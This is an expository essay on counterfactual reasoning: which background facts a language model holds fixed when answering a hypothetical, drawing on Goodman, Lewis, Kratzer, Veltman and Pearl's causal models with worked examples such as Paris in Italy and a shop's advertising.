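# Which facts a model should hold fixed when a user asks for a hypothetical

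## What does a request for a hypothetical leave unsaid?

People often ask language models hypothetical questions to find out how things would be if some fact were different. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give this example in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*: "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" They count Italy as the correct answer.

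To answer "Italy", a person has to drop the fact that Paris is in France and keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The user stated neither choice, and most people who answer the question never notice making them. The wording implies that Paris is no longer in France, since a city can hardly be in both countries. But it doesn't imply that the tower is still in Paris, because a tower that stayed in France while Paris went elsewhere would fit the wording just as well.

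The *supposition* is what the user asks the model to treat as true for the answer, here that Paris is in Italy. *Background facts* are everything true in the actual world, or in a text the user has supplied, that the supposition does not mention. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have been the case had something been different, such as "if Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy". The name is a little misleading because, although most what-if questions start from something false, the "if" part can turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example that if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he shows now, which is a reason to suspect that he did ingest it.

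The fourth term is *possible world*, meaning a complete way things could be. Philosophers use possible worlds to state when a counterfactual is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes the actual world as one all-encompassing situation among many that might have come about instead. For example, a distant star might never have given light, and armies might have lost the battles they won. A possible world settles every such matter, while a supposition settles only one, so there are a great many possible worlds in which Paris is in Italy. In some of them the Eiffel Tower stands beside the Seine, in others Gustave Eiffel's company built it in Lyon, and in others nobody built it. The user wants to hear about only some of these worlds, but has told the model only that Paris is in Italy, which is true in all of them.

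Much simpler counterfactuals have the same gap. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only given oxygen in the room, a dry match, little wind, enough friction, the conservation of energy and other conditions, with no obvious end to the list. The speaker also cannot mean to keep every other actual fact, because those include the facts that the match did not light, that it is unburnt and that the room is dark. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are *cotenable* with the supposition, meaning those that would still hold if it were true. He saw that this is circular, because finding out which facts would still hold requires already knowing what would have happened if someone had struck the match, which was the original question.

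### Three kinds of background fact

A more everyday request is "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 220 open-ended what-if questions collected to test language models. The background facts behind this request fall into three groups.

Some of the facts a request leaves unstated must change. If a user asks about a world where hardly anyone owns a smartphone, it cannot still be true that a large share of the world's photographs come from smartphones. Other facts depend on the supposition through cause and effect rather than logic. People could in principle summon taxis through an app on some other device, but an answer that left today's ride-hailing companies exactly as they are would be poor.

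Other background facts should stay. Laptops, the web and mobile phones with keypads were all in wide use before the smartphone, and the supposition gives no reason to remove them. Nor does it give any reason to change the height of Mount Everest or the outcome of the Second World War. Part of the difficulty is that the facts that should stay vastly outnumber the others, and the user and the model leave almost all of them unmentioned.

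Supposing that smartphones failed leaves the remaining facts open. Wang and colleagues allow that one valid answer may emphasise a slower spread of the mobile Internet, another the portable devices that people would have carried instead, and a third the different ways in which they would have coordinated their social lives. The user also hasn't said why smartphones failed, and a world in which they stayed too expensive differs from one in which governments restricted them. A model can reasonably pick one of these possibilities and say that it has done so, or describe several. Wang and colleagues require an answer to stay faithful to the premise and to support the consequences it describes with a coherent causal structure. Two good answers can therefore disagree about the outcome, but an answer with a plausible conclusion is unreliable if it uses assumptions that hold only in the actual world.

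Deciding which facts to keep and which to leave open is often a matter of judgement. Tablets, for example, are a different product from smartphones, so a model might leave them in place. But they reached the mass market using smartphone software, and might not have done so without it.

Two further questions from Yamin and colleagues suggest that whether a fact should stay fixed depends on the hypothetical. In one, the user moves New York to Canada and asks which country the Eiffel Tower would be in. The answer is still France, but it would be Spain if the user had moved Paris there instead, even though the two suppositions are worded almost identically. The other question is what language people would speak in Paris if the city were in Spain. "Spanish" comes to mind first, but Parisians would presumably still be speaking French if the border had moved only last year. The user has not said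 when or how Paris became Spanish, so it is unclear whether the language should change.

The surrounding conversation sometimes helps show which facts to hold fixed. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Julius Caesar in charge during the Korean War. In a discussion of Caesar's brutality, it sounds right to say he would have used the atom bomb, because the speakers hold his character fixed and give him a modern arsenal. "Catapults" may sound better if they are discussing his choice of weapons, because they now hold his Roman equipment fixed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists expect context to play a role in solving Goodman's problem, but that it is hard to spell out how. A user who types a one-line request gives the model very little context.

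### What a language model has to go on

A language model draws on two sources when it generates an answer. One is its *parametric knowledge*, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines as the knowledge that a model acquires during training and that its weights encode. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The other source is the prompt, the text that the user and the surrounding software supply.

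*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code-writing models, offers a practical way to tell the two apart. It divides each prompt into a query and its context, and counts the model's answer to the query alone as its parametric knowledge on that point. For example, a model asked only where the Eiffel Tower stands will answer France. A *knowledge conflict* arises when the context contradicts what the model would answer without it, as a counterfactual supposition does almost by design.

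In a simple conflict of this kind, a user tells a model "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks it for the capital of Poland. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses such prompts, where the prompt supports London and the model's memory supports Warsaw, and points out that a model should not always follow the same source. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that final has an outdated fact in its weights, and a user who supplies the new result will usually want the model to go by the prompt. But a model should also withstand prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in its input, and there it may do better to trust what it learned in training. Augenstein thinks researchers have not sufficiently explored when context should overwrite parametric knowledge.

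A hypothetical is harder because the model needs both the prompt and its memory to answer. If it used only the prompt, it could not answer the question about the Eiffel Tower, because the prompt doesn't include the tower's city. If it used only its memory, it would answer France. To answer correctly, it must take the country of Paris from the prompt and the location of the tower from memory. Yamin and colleagues call the first ability *contextual override* and the second *selective retrieval*. They therefore doubt that techniques for making a model rely on its context alone help much with counterfactuals, although the same techniques can help when a document simply corrects an old fact.

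A user who asks for a hypothetical states one change but doesn't list the other learned facts it suspends. The wording may not even show that the change bears on the question. If the user supposes that Paris is in Spain and asks about the language of Paris, both the supposition and the question mention the city. If the user supposes that Paris is in Italy and asks about the Eiffel Tower, the model has to recall that the tower is in Paris to see that the supposition is relevant. Yamin and colleagues regard this second case as more challenging.

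A person might infer that the Eiffel Tower is in France from two other facts, that it is in Paris and that Paris is in France, and drop the conclusion if either fact is set aside. A model has presumably also learned the conclusion directly, from many texts that call the tower a French landmark. Setting aside "Paris is in France" does not by itself weaken that association.

### Where the choice matters

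The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) mentions reviews of clinical decisions and analyses of system failures as uses of counterfactual questions. In such work, the answer can depend on which facts are held fixed.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would make a different answer correct. In one case, a 50 kg man with a suspected clot in the lung needs a first dose of the anticoagulant heparin. The case gives a volume of distribution (roughly, the volume through which the drug spreads) of 60 mL per kilogram and a target concentration of 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. If the man weighed 100 kg, the dose would be 3,000 units, assuming the target concentration and the volume *per kilogram* stayed the same. Someone who held the *total* volume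 fixed at 3 litres would get 1,500 units again, half of what the heavier patient needs.

The outcome of a legal case can depend on which facts are held fixed. US employers may not take certain actions against a worker "because of" sex, and in *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020) the US Supreme Court applied a but-for test to that phrase: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Gerald Bostock was a man attracted to men. Krishnamurthi and Salib, in *Bostock and Conceptual Causation*, explain that the majority treated being a man and being attracted to men as two characteristics and changed only the first. The comparison is then with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have had no such reason to dismiss. Justice Alito, dissenting, regarded sexual orientation as a characteristic distinct from sex. His side can also claim to change one thing if it holds Bostock's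 homosexuality fixed, but the comparison is then with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer might well have dismissed too.

Planning relies on counterfactuals about the past. In experiments that the psychologist Ruth Byrne describes and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, people who used certain counterfactual thoughts about an event to form plans did better in similar situations later. People who dwelt on how things could have been worse did not improve. A traveller who thinks "if I had left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught the train" is holding the timetable and the length of the walk fixed. The thought is a good guide to tomorrow only if both stay the same.

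In storytelling the background facts come from the user's own text. For *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019), crowdworkers wrote an alternative to the second sentence of a short story, and other workers then rewrote the ending to fit, with as few edits as possible. For example, the heroine might originally drive to her sister's wedding, get a flat tyre and miss the ceremony. If she takes the train in the new version, the flat tyre has to go, but the sister and the wedding should stay. The writer can decide whether she now arrives in time.

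## Can the rule be to change as little as possible?

An obvious rule for hypotheticals is to make the supposition true and change as little else as possible. Someone following it would move Paris to Italy and then change only what the move requires. Philosophers have been trying to turn this rule into a definition for decades. Their main difficulty is that there are usually several ways to make a supposition true, and each preserves a fact that the others give up.

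### Goodman's list of true conditions

Goodman held that "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true when "it lit" follows logically from "I struck it" together with laws of nature and some true statements about the circumstances. He then had to say which true statements a person may use. Dohrn's *Counterfactual Conditionals* (2020) goes through the answers Goodman tried, and their failures show what is wrong with keeping as many truths as possible.

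When we suppose that the match was struck, we can't hold every truth fixed, because one of those truths is that it wasn't struck. Adding that truth to the supposition produces a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The natural fix is to keep only truths that are consistent with the supposition, meaning that both could hold together. Goodman's counterexample is about Jones, who is in neither North Carolina nor South Carolina. If we suppose that he were in one of them, the truth that he is not in South Carolina is consistent with the supposition, so he would be in North Carolina. By the same reasoning, he would be in South Carolina, because he is not in North Carolina either. Most people would accept neither conclusion, since nothing settles which Carolina he would be in.

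The match example raises the same problem. If we hold fixed that the match was dry, well made and surrounded by oxygen, it follows that it would have lit if someone had struck it. But if we hold fixed that it did not light, along with the oxygen and the good workmanship, it follows that it would have been damp if someone had struck it. This second argument is as valid as the first, but it doesn't give a good answer to the hypothetical.

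Goodman's way of ruling out the second was to demand cotenability. With A > C as shorthand for "if A were the case, C would be the case", his condition comes to this:

The conditional "if A were true, C would be true" is true if and only if C follows from A, the laws and a set of true statements, none of which would be false if A were true.

The symbol > appears on both sides, which is the circle that Goodman saw no way out of.

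Goodman also noticed that wording affects which facts people keep. It seems right that if New York City were in Georgia, it would be in the South. It seems just as right that if Georgia included New York City, Georgia would not lie entirely in the South. The two suppositions are logically equivalent, but in the first case people keep Georgia's borders and move the city, and in the second they keep the city where it is and extend the state's borders. He thought that without this hint from the word order, we would not know which conclusion to draw. The Paris example works the same way. A user who writes "if Paris were in Italy" may be picturing a city with Italian weather, while "if Italy included Paris" suggests a much larger Italy and a Paris with its usual weather.

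### The closest worlds

In 1968 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a definition that does without Goodman's list. He started from a procedure that philosophers call the Ramsey test, after Frank Ramsey. You add the supposition to your stock of beliefs, make whatever adjustments you need to keep the beliefs consistent, and then check whether the conclusion holds. Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world. In his account, a *selection function* f takes a supposition A and a world w and picks out one world, the one where A is true and which otherwise differs least from w:

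A > C is true at w if and only if C is true at f(A, w).

If A is already true at w, the function has to pick w, because any other world would differ from w. If A is impossible, Stalnaker's definition makes the conditional automatically true, which is a poor result for suppositions about impossible things.

David Lewis developed a similar theory at about the same time. His 1973 book *Counterfactuals* opens with kangaroos that have no tails. They would topple over, Lewis thought, because they do topple over in the worlds that resemble ours as closely as their lack of tails permits. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives the general condition:

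A > C is true if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world, overall, than any world where A is true and C is false.

Like Stalnaker, Lewis added that A > C is automatically true if no possible world makes A true. If there are closest worlds where A is true, the condition means that C holds in all of them.

The two definitions differ over ties. Suppose the closest worlds with Jones in North Carolina are as close as the closest ones with him in South Carolina. On Lewis's definition, it is then false that he would be in North Carolina and false that he would be in South Carolina, but true that he would be in one or the other. Stalnaker's function has to select a single world, so one of the two answers is true even if nothing in the situation favours it. Lewis's definition is more useful for answering what-if questions, because a tie between worlds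 is a reason to leave a detail open.

Neither definition mentions cotenable facts. Supposedly, the match stays dry in the closest worlds because striking a dry match departs less from actuality than wetting the match and then striking it. But the world with the damp match also resembles the actual world in one way, since the match stays unlit in both. Whether the definitions work therefore depends on what "closer" means.

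Dohrn doubts that the Ramsey test leads to minimal change. A sensible person who gives up a belief looks at which other beliefs rested on it, rather than trying to save as many as possible. Dohrn also points out that worlds contain facts nobody knows. If there is an unnoticed gas leak in the room, it may be true that striking the match would have caused an explosion, although nobody would conclude this by revising their beliefs, however carefully.

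### Why one more detail can reverse the answer

Closeness explains why adding a detail to a supposition can reverse its outcome, which simpler theories of counterfactuals struggle with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has lost a race. If she were an Olympic athlete, she would have won. If she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, she would have lost. If she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg and her opponents were snails, she would have won. Philosophers call this a Sobel sequence, after Howard Sobel.

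This could not happen if "if A, then C" required C to hold in every relevant world where A holds. Every world where she is an athlete with a broken leg is also a world where she is an athlete, so anything that held in all the worlds where she is an athlete would hold in those with the broken leg too. On Lewis's account, each supposition has its own closest worlds. Her legs are fine in the closest worlds where she is an athlete. The worlds where she has a broken leg are further away, and those with the snails are further still.

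Added details can change the answer in the Paris case too. If Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would presumably be in Italy. If Paris were in Italy and the French had moved the tower to Lyon beforehand, it would be in France. If Italy had then annexed Lyon as well, the tower would be in Italy again. So when a user adds a detail to a hypothetical, a model's previous answer may no longer be correct, even though nothing the user said earlier has changed. Most added details don't affect the answer. For example, flipping a switch would turn on the light whether or not someone had painted the switch red.

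Chains of counterfactuals can fail for the same reason. Stalnaker gives an example about J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. But it doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor. The second step implicitly holds fixed that Hoover was an American, which the first step had already changed. Someone who works out a long hypothetical one step at a time can make this mistake even if each step looks right.

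Some philosophers still defend the simpler theory. They point out that Sobel sequences sound bad in reverse. After "if she were an athlete with a broken leg, she would have lost", it is odd to say "if she were an athlete, she would have won". They explain both orders by saying that the first mention of a broken leg widens the range of worlds under discussion, and that the range stays wide. But they also need to say which worlds are added, and some of them answer that the most similar ones are, so they need an account of similarity as much as their opponents do.

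### Nixon's button

In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine showed that judging hypotheticals by similarity in its everyday sense gives wrong answers. Suppose Richard Nixon had a working button that would launch a nuclear attack, he never pressed it, and there is never a nuclear war. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been one. But consider two worlds where he presses it. In one, the missiles launch and cities burn. In the other, a tiny fault stops the signal in the wire, and life goes on much as it actually did. The second world is far more like ours, so a rule of changing as little as possible implies that nothing much would have happened.

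Lewis replied by working out what kind of similarity would give the right answer. He assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, so any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either alike at all times or alike at none. He used "miracle" to mean an event that breaks the laws of the actual world. He then compared four sorts of world in which Nixon presses the button.

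| World | Breaches of actual law | Match with actual history | War? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One tiny miracle just before the press | Exact until then, very poor afterwards | Yes |
| 2 | None | Never exact, even in the remote past | Not specified |
| 3 | One tiny miracle before the press, another after it | Exact until the first, approximate afterwards | No |
| 4 | One tiny miracle before the press, an enormous one after it | Exact before, and exact again soon afterwards | No |

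In the first world, a small miracle makes a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and events then follow the laws of nature. Lewis wanted this world to count as the closest. The second world needs no miracle, but only because its entire past differs from ours, perhaps in ways nobody could work out. For the first world to be closer, a long stretch of exact match with our past must matter more than avoiding a small miracle.

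The third is Fine's world, where the signal dies on its way to the rockets. It resembles ours closely but not exactly. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and there is less gin in the bottle. Lewis concluded that this kind of near match must not be worth even one extra small miracle. In the fourth world, a gigantic miracle wipes away every trace, down to the fingerprints and the light that escaped through the window. From then on the future is exactly the actual one, and even that must not be enough to pay for so large a miracle. From these comparisons Lewis drew an order of priorities:

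1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give approximate similarity in particular facts little or no weight, even where people care about those facts a great deal.

Under the fourth priority in Lewis's ranking, a hypothetical outcome's close resemblance to the actual present is no reason to believe it. Asked what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, a person might invent a substitute gadget that leaves today's world almost as it is. The gadget needs support from something else, such as the demand for mobile internet or the technology of the time. The ranking also leaves almost all of the past unchanged, which works for the example of Nixon's button but not for every hypothetical.

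### Jones's hat

The philosopher Pavel Tichý published another counterexample in 1976, about a different Jones who always wears his hat in bad weather. In fine weather, whether he wears it is random. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing his hat. If the weather had been fine, would he have been wearing it?

Nearly everyone would say we can't tell. But a person who changes as little as possible has to say yes, because the man is already wearing the hat, he could keep it on in fine weather, and taking it off would be one more change.

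Lewis's ranking handles this. Whether Jones has a hat on is the sort of particular fact that the fourth priority discounts. If it has no weight, fine-weather worlds with the hat and those without it can be equally close, so it is not true that he would have been wearing it. Lewis was less sure that such facts should *always* have no weight. He admitted that they seem to need some weight in Sidney Morgenbesser's example about a bet on a coin toss, and wrote that he would like to know why the cases give different results.

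Veltman (2005), in *Making Counterfactual Assumptions*, adds to the difficulty with a variant that a former student, Frank Mulkens, suggested. Jones flips a coin each morning before he opens the curtains. If the weather is fine, he wears his hat on heads and not on tails. In bad weather he wears it regardless. Today the coin landed heads and it is raining. If the weather had been fine, he would have been wearing his hat. That verdict depends on holding fixed a particular fact, that the coin landed heads. Veltman asks why such a fact should matter in this variant if it didn't in the original case.

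Lewis has a partial answer. If the rain could have stopped after the toss, the toss is part of the history that his second priority holds fixed. But if the weather would have had to be different starting the night before, the toss comes after the two histories diverge, and it is unclear what keeps the coin on heads.

Veltman explains the two stories by which facts depend on which, rather than by timing. In both stories Jones is wearing his hat because the weather is bad, so once we give up the bad weather, we lose that reason to assume he is wearing it. In the second story the coin landed heads independently of the weather, so we keep that result, and it gives us a new reason to assume the hat. Veltman writes that "Facts stand and fall together". A person who makes a counterfactual assumption gives up whatever depended on the facts they had to drop, and tries to keep the facts that depended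 on nothing else. This seems to me the right account of the hat, but it replaces "change as little as possible" with a more demanding rule, because we have to know which facts depend on which.

### Two ways to move Paris

Veltman's proposal belongs to a family of theories called *premise semantics*, which go back to Goodman's idea that a conclusion follows from the supposition plus further premises. The linguist Angelika Kratzer gave the idea one of its standard forms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the conversation supplies two collections of statements. The first contains statements we must keep, such as certain laws, and the second contains ordinary background facts, which we try to keep but may have to give up. A *premise set* consists of the supposition, everything in the first collection, and as much of the second as fits without contradiction. There may be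 several such sets, and a counterfactual is true only if its conclusion follows from every one.

The Paris example needs three background facts:

- Paris is in France.
- The tower is in Paris.
- The tower is in France.

Two geographic rules stay fixed. A city or a tower is in only one country, and anything in Paris is in whatever country Paris is in.

Now suppose that Paris is in Italy. The first fact has to go, because Paris cannot be in both countries. Each of the other two is consistent with the supposition taken alone, but they can't both stay. If the tower is in Paris and Paris is in Italy, the tower is in Italy and so not in France. That leaves two premise sets, and neither has room for another of the three facts:

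- Paris is in Italy, and the tower is in Paris. It follows that the tower is in Italy.
- Paris is in Italy, and the tower is in France. It follows that the tower is not in Paris.

Each set keeps one of the three facts and gives up the other two. One set puts the tower in Italy and the other puts it in France, so all that follows from both is that it would be in one country or the other. The Jones in Carolina example has the same problem, but here most people do have a definite answer.

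Counting facts more finely doesn't break the tie. Someone who favours Italy can add that the tower is on the Champ de Mars and a short walk from the Seine, while someone who favours France can add that it is in the same country as Lyon and in the same country as Marseille. Either side can lengthen its list indefinitely, so the totals reflect only how someone chose to describe the situation.

Some facts have to count as more basic than others. Veltman tries to identify them with the notion of a *basis*, a smallest set of facts that, given the laws, determines all the rest. To make room for a supposition, we remove as little as we can from the basis, and everything that depended on the removed facts goes too. This works for the hat example. In the version with the coin, the basis consists of the bad weather and the coin landing heads. If we remove the bad weather, the coin has still landed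 heads, so Jones would still be wearing his hat.

But the Paris facts have two bases. One is "Paris is in France" and "the tower is in Paris", which together imply that the tower is in France. The other is "the tower is in Paris" and "the tower is in France", which together imply that Paris is in France. If we start from the second basis and suppose that Paris is in Italy, we can drop either fact, and if we drop "the tower is in Paris", the tower stays in France. Veltman's definition takes every basis into account, so it still gives no answer for these facts.

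The definition leaves out something people know, which is how the facts depend on each other. The Eiffel Tower is in France because it is in Paris and Paris is in France, so the tower's country depends on the city's and not the reverse. If the definition includes this dependence, a hypothetical that puts Paris in Italy also changes the tower's country, and the answer is Italy.

Veltman discusses two cases that point to the same gap. In Kratzer's example, King Ludwig of Bavaria is in his castle whenever the flag is up and the lights are on. Right now the lights are on, but the flag is down and the King is away. Kratzer judges that if the flag were up, the King would be in the castle. Veltman compares this with a story about three sisters who share a bed that holds two. Billie and Carol are in it, and Ann is on the floor. If Ann were in the bed, Carol might be on the floor, but so might Billie.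 The two stories have the same logical form, so no rule based only on logical form can give a definite answer to the first and leave the second open. Veltman suggests that the difference may have to do with flags and lights being signs of the King's presence, but admits to having no idea how to model it. Schulz's *Counterfactual Conditionals and Dynamic Laws* fills part of this gap by combining Veltman's approach with a representation of which facts cause which.

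Some statements also look like independent facts when they are not. In another of Kratzer's examples, a careless keeper at the Hamburg zoo leaves open a compound of zebras, giraffes and gazelles, and a zebra escapes. If a different animal had escaped, would it have been a zebra? The statement "a zebra escaped" was true only because a particular animal escaped and that animal was a zebra. Once we suppose that a different animal escaped, we no longer have a reason to keep the statement, even though we could do so without contradiction because there were other zebras. The animal could just as well have been a giraffe.

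We usually hold laws fixed and give up particular facts that conflict with them. For example, John's iron rowing boat filled with rain and sank. If it had been made of wood, it would not have sunk, because we keep the law that wood floats and give up the fact that the boat sank. Veltman also counts the rules of chess as laws, and even Jones's unfailing habit of wearing a hat in the rain.

### Does similarity explain anything?

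Lewis proved in 1981 that Kratzer's premise semantics is equivalent to his own similarity approach, provided that some worlds can't be compared in closeness. So the choice between premises and similarity makes little difference to the logic. The main difficulty in both theories is saying which facts matter.

Hilary Putnam, in a foreword to Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, objected that similarity restates the intuition it should explain. The Nixon case supports this objection. Lewis ranked the world with the war as closer than the world where the signal dies because the counterfactual about Nixon would otherwise come out false. He wrote that we have to use what we know about counterfactuals to find the right similarity relation, "not the other way around".

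The ranking still has content, because one built to fit the case of Nixon's button also has consequences for Jones's hat, and those could have been wrong. Lewis held that we should test the definition and the ranking together, since the definition alone predicts very little. But someone who doesn't already know what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button can't find out from an intuitive sense of how alike two worlds are. Kratzer complained that the theory "stays vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp". The philosopher Michael Morreau has gone further and used Arrow's theorem, a result about the impossibility of certain voting systems, to argue that there may be no satisfactory way to combine many respects of similarity into one overall measure.

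The usual reply is that context determines which facts to hold fixed. Lewis argued that counterfactuals are vague, so an accurate theory of them should be vague in the same places, and the conversation removes as much of the vagueness as the speakers need. He wrote that it is right to say either that Quine's Caesar would use the atom bomb or that he would use catapults, "though not to say both together". Stalnaker doubts that closeness needs to be defined without counterfactuals.

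This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of what people mean. It also shows that "Italy" is not the only possible answer about the tower. In a conversation about how determined the French were to have a great iron monument for the World's Fair of 1889, someone might well say that if Paris had been in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would have been in Lyon. The speakers are holding fixed that the tower was a French project and letting its city change. In a conversation about redrawing today's borders, the same people would keep the tower in Paris and say that it would be in Italy.

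## Should the causes of the supposed event change too?

If Paris moves to Italy, the Eiffel Tower goes with it, because the tower's country depends on the city's. Knowing which facts depend on which helps us work out much of what follows from a supposition, but not whether to change the facts that the supposed event depends on. Jones wears his hat because of the rain, but the rain has causes too, such as the air pressure the night before. If we suppose that the weather had been fine, should we also suppose that the pressure had been different?

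Facts that the supposed change causally affects are *downstream* of it, and facts among its causes are *upstream*. Theories of counterfactuals allow downstream facts to change, but they differ on whether upstream facts can change too, and this can change the answer.

A shop advertises in every cold week and never in a warm one. After a warm week, the owner asks, "What if we had advertised?" We could imagine the shop advertising in that warm week, against its usual practice. Or we could reason that the shop would only have advertised if the week had been cold, and so imagine a cold week. If warm weather is good for sales, the two approaches will give different sales estimates.

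### The shop's equations

A *structural causal model* is a way of writing down what depends on what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the approach. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, follow Pearl in defining such a model by three parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model explains;
- one equation for each explained variable, which computes its value from its causes.

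For the shop, let W be 1 in a warm week and 0 in a cold one, let A be 1 if the shop advertises and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be the week's sales. The two equations are

A := 1 − W

S := 20A + 5W + U

Advertising adds 20 to sales and warm weather adds 5. U stands for everything else that affects sales, such as a street festival or a rival closing, and it averages 10 in both warm and cold weeks. Half of all weeks are warm. W and U are the background variables.

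The sign := shows that each equation runs in one direction. In the first equation, the weather determines whether the shop advertises, so cancelling the advertisements wouldn't make the town warmer.

In the week the owner is asking about, the weather was warm, the shop didn't advertise, and sales were 32. Pearl's method for answering the question has three steps.

1. *Abduction*: infer the unobserved factors from what happened. Since 32 = 20 × 0 + 5 × 1 + U, U must have been 27. Something made this an exceptionally good week.
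2. *Action*: replace the equation for advertising with A := 1 and leave everything else alone. This is an *intervention*, which means setting one variable by hand while leaving its causes as they were.
3. *Prediction*: recompute whatever is downstream. Sales come to 20 + 5 + 27 = 52.

The second step cuts the link between the weather and the advertising. In the actual world, anyone who saw the shop's advertisements could infer that the week was cold. After an intervention they no longer could, because the advertising now has a different explanation, or none. In this example the sales figure determines U exactly. When the observations are consistent with several values of U, the first step gives probabilities for those values and the third gives probabilities for the outcome.

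### Four answers to the owner's question

The same equations can produce three other answers, depending on which facts we hold fixed.

| Sales | Weather | Other influences (U) | Practice of advertising only in cold weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Stays warm | Stay at 27 | Suspended for this week |
| 47 | Becomes cold | Stay at 27 | Kept |
| 32.5 | Average of warm and cold | Average, 10 | Suspended |
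| 30 | Cold, as in every week with advertising | Average, 10 | Kept |

The 47 comes from *backtracking*, which means changing earlier facts to explain how the supposition came to be true. If the shop advertised, the week must have been cold, so sales are 20 + 0 + 27. That is only 15 more than the actual 32, because the shop gains 20 from advertising but loses 5 from the weather.

The owner should expect sales of 32.5 (20 + 2.5 + 10) in a week with advertising if nothing else is known about that week. That figure is misleading as an answer about this particular week, because it implies that advertising would have raised sales by half a unit, when its effect in the equation is 20. It compares an exceptional week without advertising to an average week with it, and so leaves out whatever made the actual week exceptional.

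The figure of 30 is an even worse answer for the owner, because it suggests that advertising would have reduced the shop's sales. It is the average for the weeks in which the shop advertised, all of which were cold.

Both lower figures answer questions that an owner might ask. Someone planning to advertise all year round would want 32.5, and someone summarising the shop's records would want 30. As von Kügelgen and colleagues explain, Pearl arranges these kinds of reasoning on a "ladder of causation", where each rung needs more information or stronger assumptions than the one below. The owner can get 30 from the sales records alone. Getting 32.5 also requires knowing how advertising and weather each affect sales, and getting 52 requires the details of the week in question as well. If a model answers a what-if question by describing how advertising campaigns usually turn out, it has replaced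 the user's week with a typical one.

Like the small miracle in Lewis's ranking, Pearl's intervention makes the supposition true by a local break with the way things normally work and leaves the earlier history alone. But Lewis's ranking holds facts fixed mainly according to their timing, while an intervention holds fixed every fact that isn't downstream of the change, including later facts. This difference determines the answer to one of the best-known puzzles about counterfactuals.

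### The coin that still lands tails

Lewis admitted he couldn't explain Sidney Morgenbesser's coin example. In Dohrn's version, someone tosses a coin whose outcome is pure chance. While it is in the air, a gambler called Lucky bets on heads. The coin lands tails and Lucky loses. It seems clearly true that if Lucky had bet on tails, he would have won.

The coin lands after the bet, so its result isn't part of the history that Lewis's ranking holds fixed. A different bet leaves traces, as pressing Nixon's button would, so from then on a world where Lucky bets differently can resemble ours only approximately. If the coin lands tails in that world, it resembles ours in how the coin fell; if it lands heads, it resembles ours in that Lucky lost. The ranking doesn't favor either outcome, so it implies only that Lucky *might* have won.

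In a causal model, the result of the bet depends on what Lucky bet and how the coin fell, and the fall of the coin doesn't depend on the bet. An intervention on the bet therefore leaves the coin on tails, and Lucky wins. This holds even though the outcome was random, because the fall of the coin is a background variable like U, and abduction fixes it at its actual value.

The same reasoning applies to the shop. Suppose sales were high because a tourist coach happened to break down outside on the Thursday, and the advertisements would have gone up on the Monday. The breakdown came after the supposed change and nobody could have predicted it, but it should still stay in the answer because the advertisements would not have affected whether the coach broke down.

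The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposed repairing Lewis's ranking along these lines, by counting only the resemblances that don't causally depend on whether the supposition is true. Paul Noordhof proposed counting those whose *probability* doesn't depend on it. Dohrn considers the debate between the two a stalemate and describes variants of the case that are counterexamples to both proposals. The causal version also creates a problem for Lewis, who wanted to explain causation using counterfactuals and can't do that if he needs causation to say which counterfactuals are true. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to answer a hypothetical.

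In a variant due to Chiwook Won, Susan tosses the coin, Lucky bets on heads, and it lands tails. If Lucky had tossed the coin himself, would it still have landed tails? Most people would say it might not have. A toss by Lucky would have been a different toss, so its result depends on the supposition and the rule doesn't allow us to hold it fixed.

Ian Phillips has objected that the judgement about Lucky's bet relies on "closet determinism". He argues that we are sure Lucky would have won by betting on tails only because we secretly believe the coin was already bound to land tails. If the toss really was a matter of chance, nothing guarantees that it would have landed the same way. Arif Ahmed replied that we need no such belief, because in counterfactual reasoning we tend to hold fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on the supposition. Dohrn sides with Ahmed and connects the practice to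 regret. Lucky can regret betting on heads, since a different bet would have won, but he can only lament that the coin fell tails. This distinction would disappear if the coin's fall became uncertain again whenever we imagined another bet.

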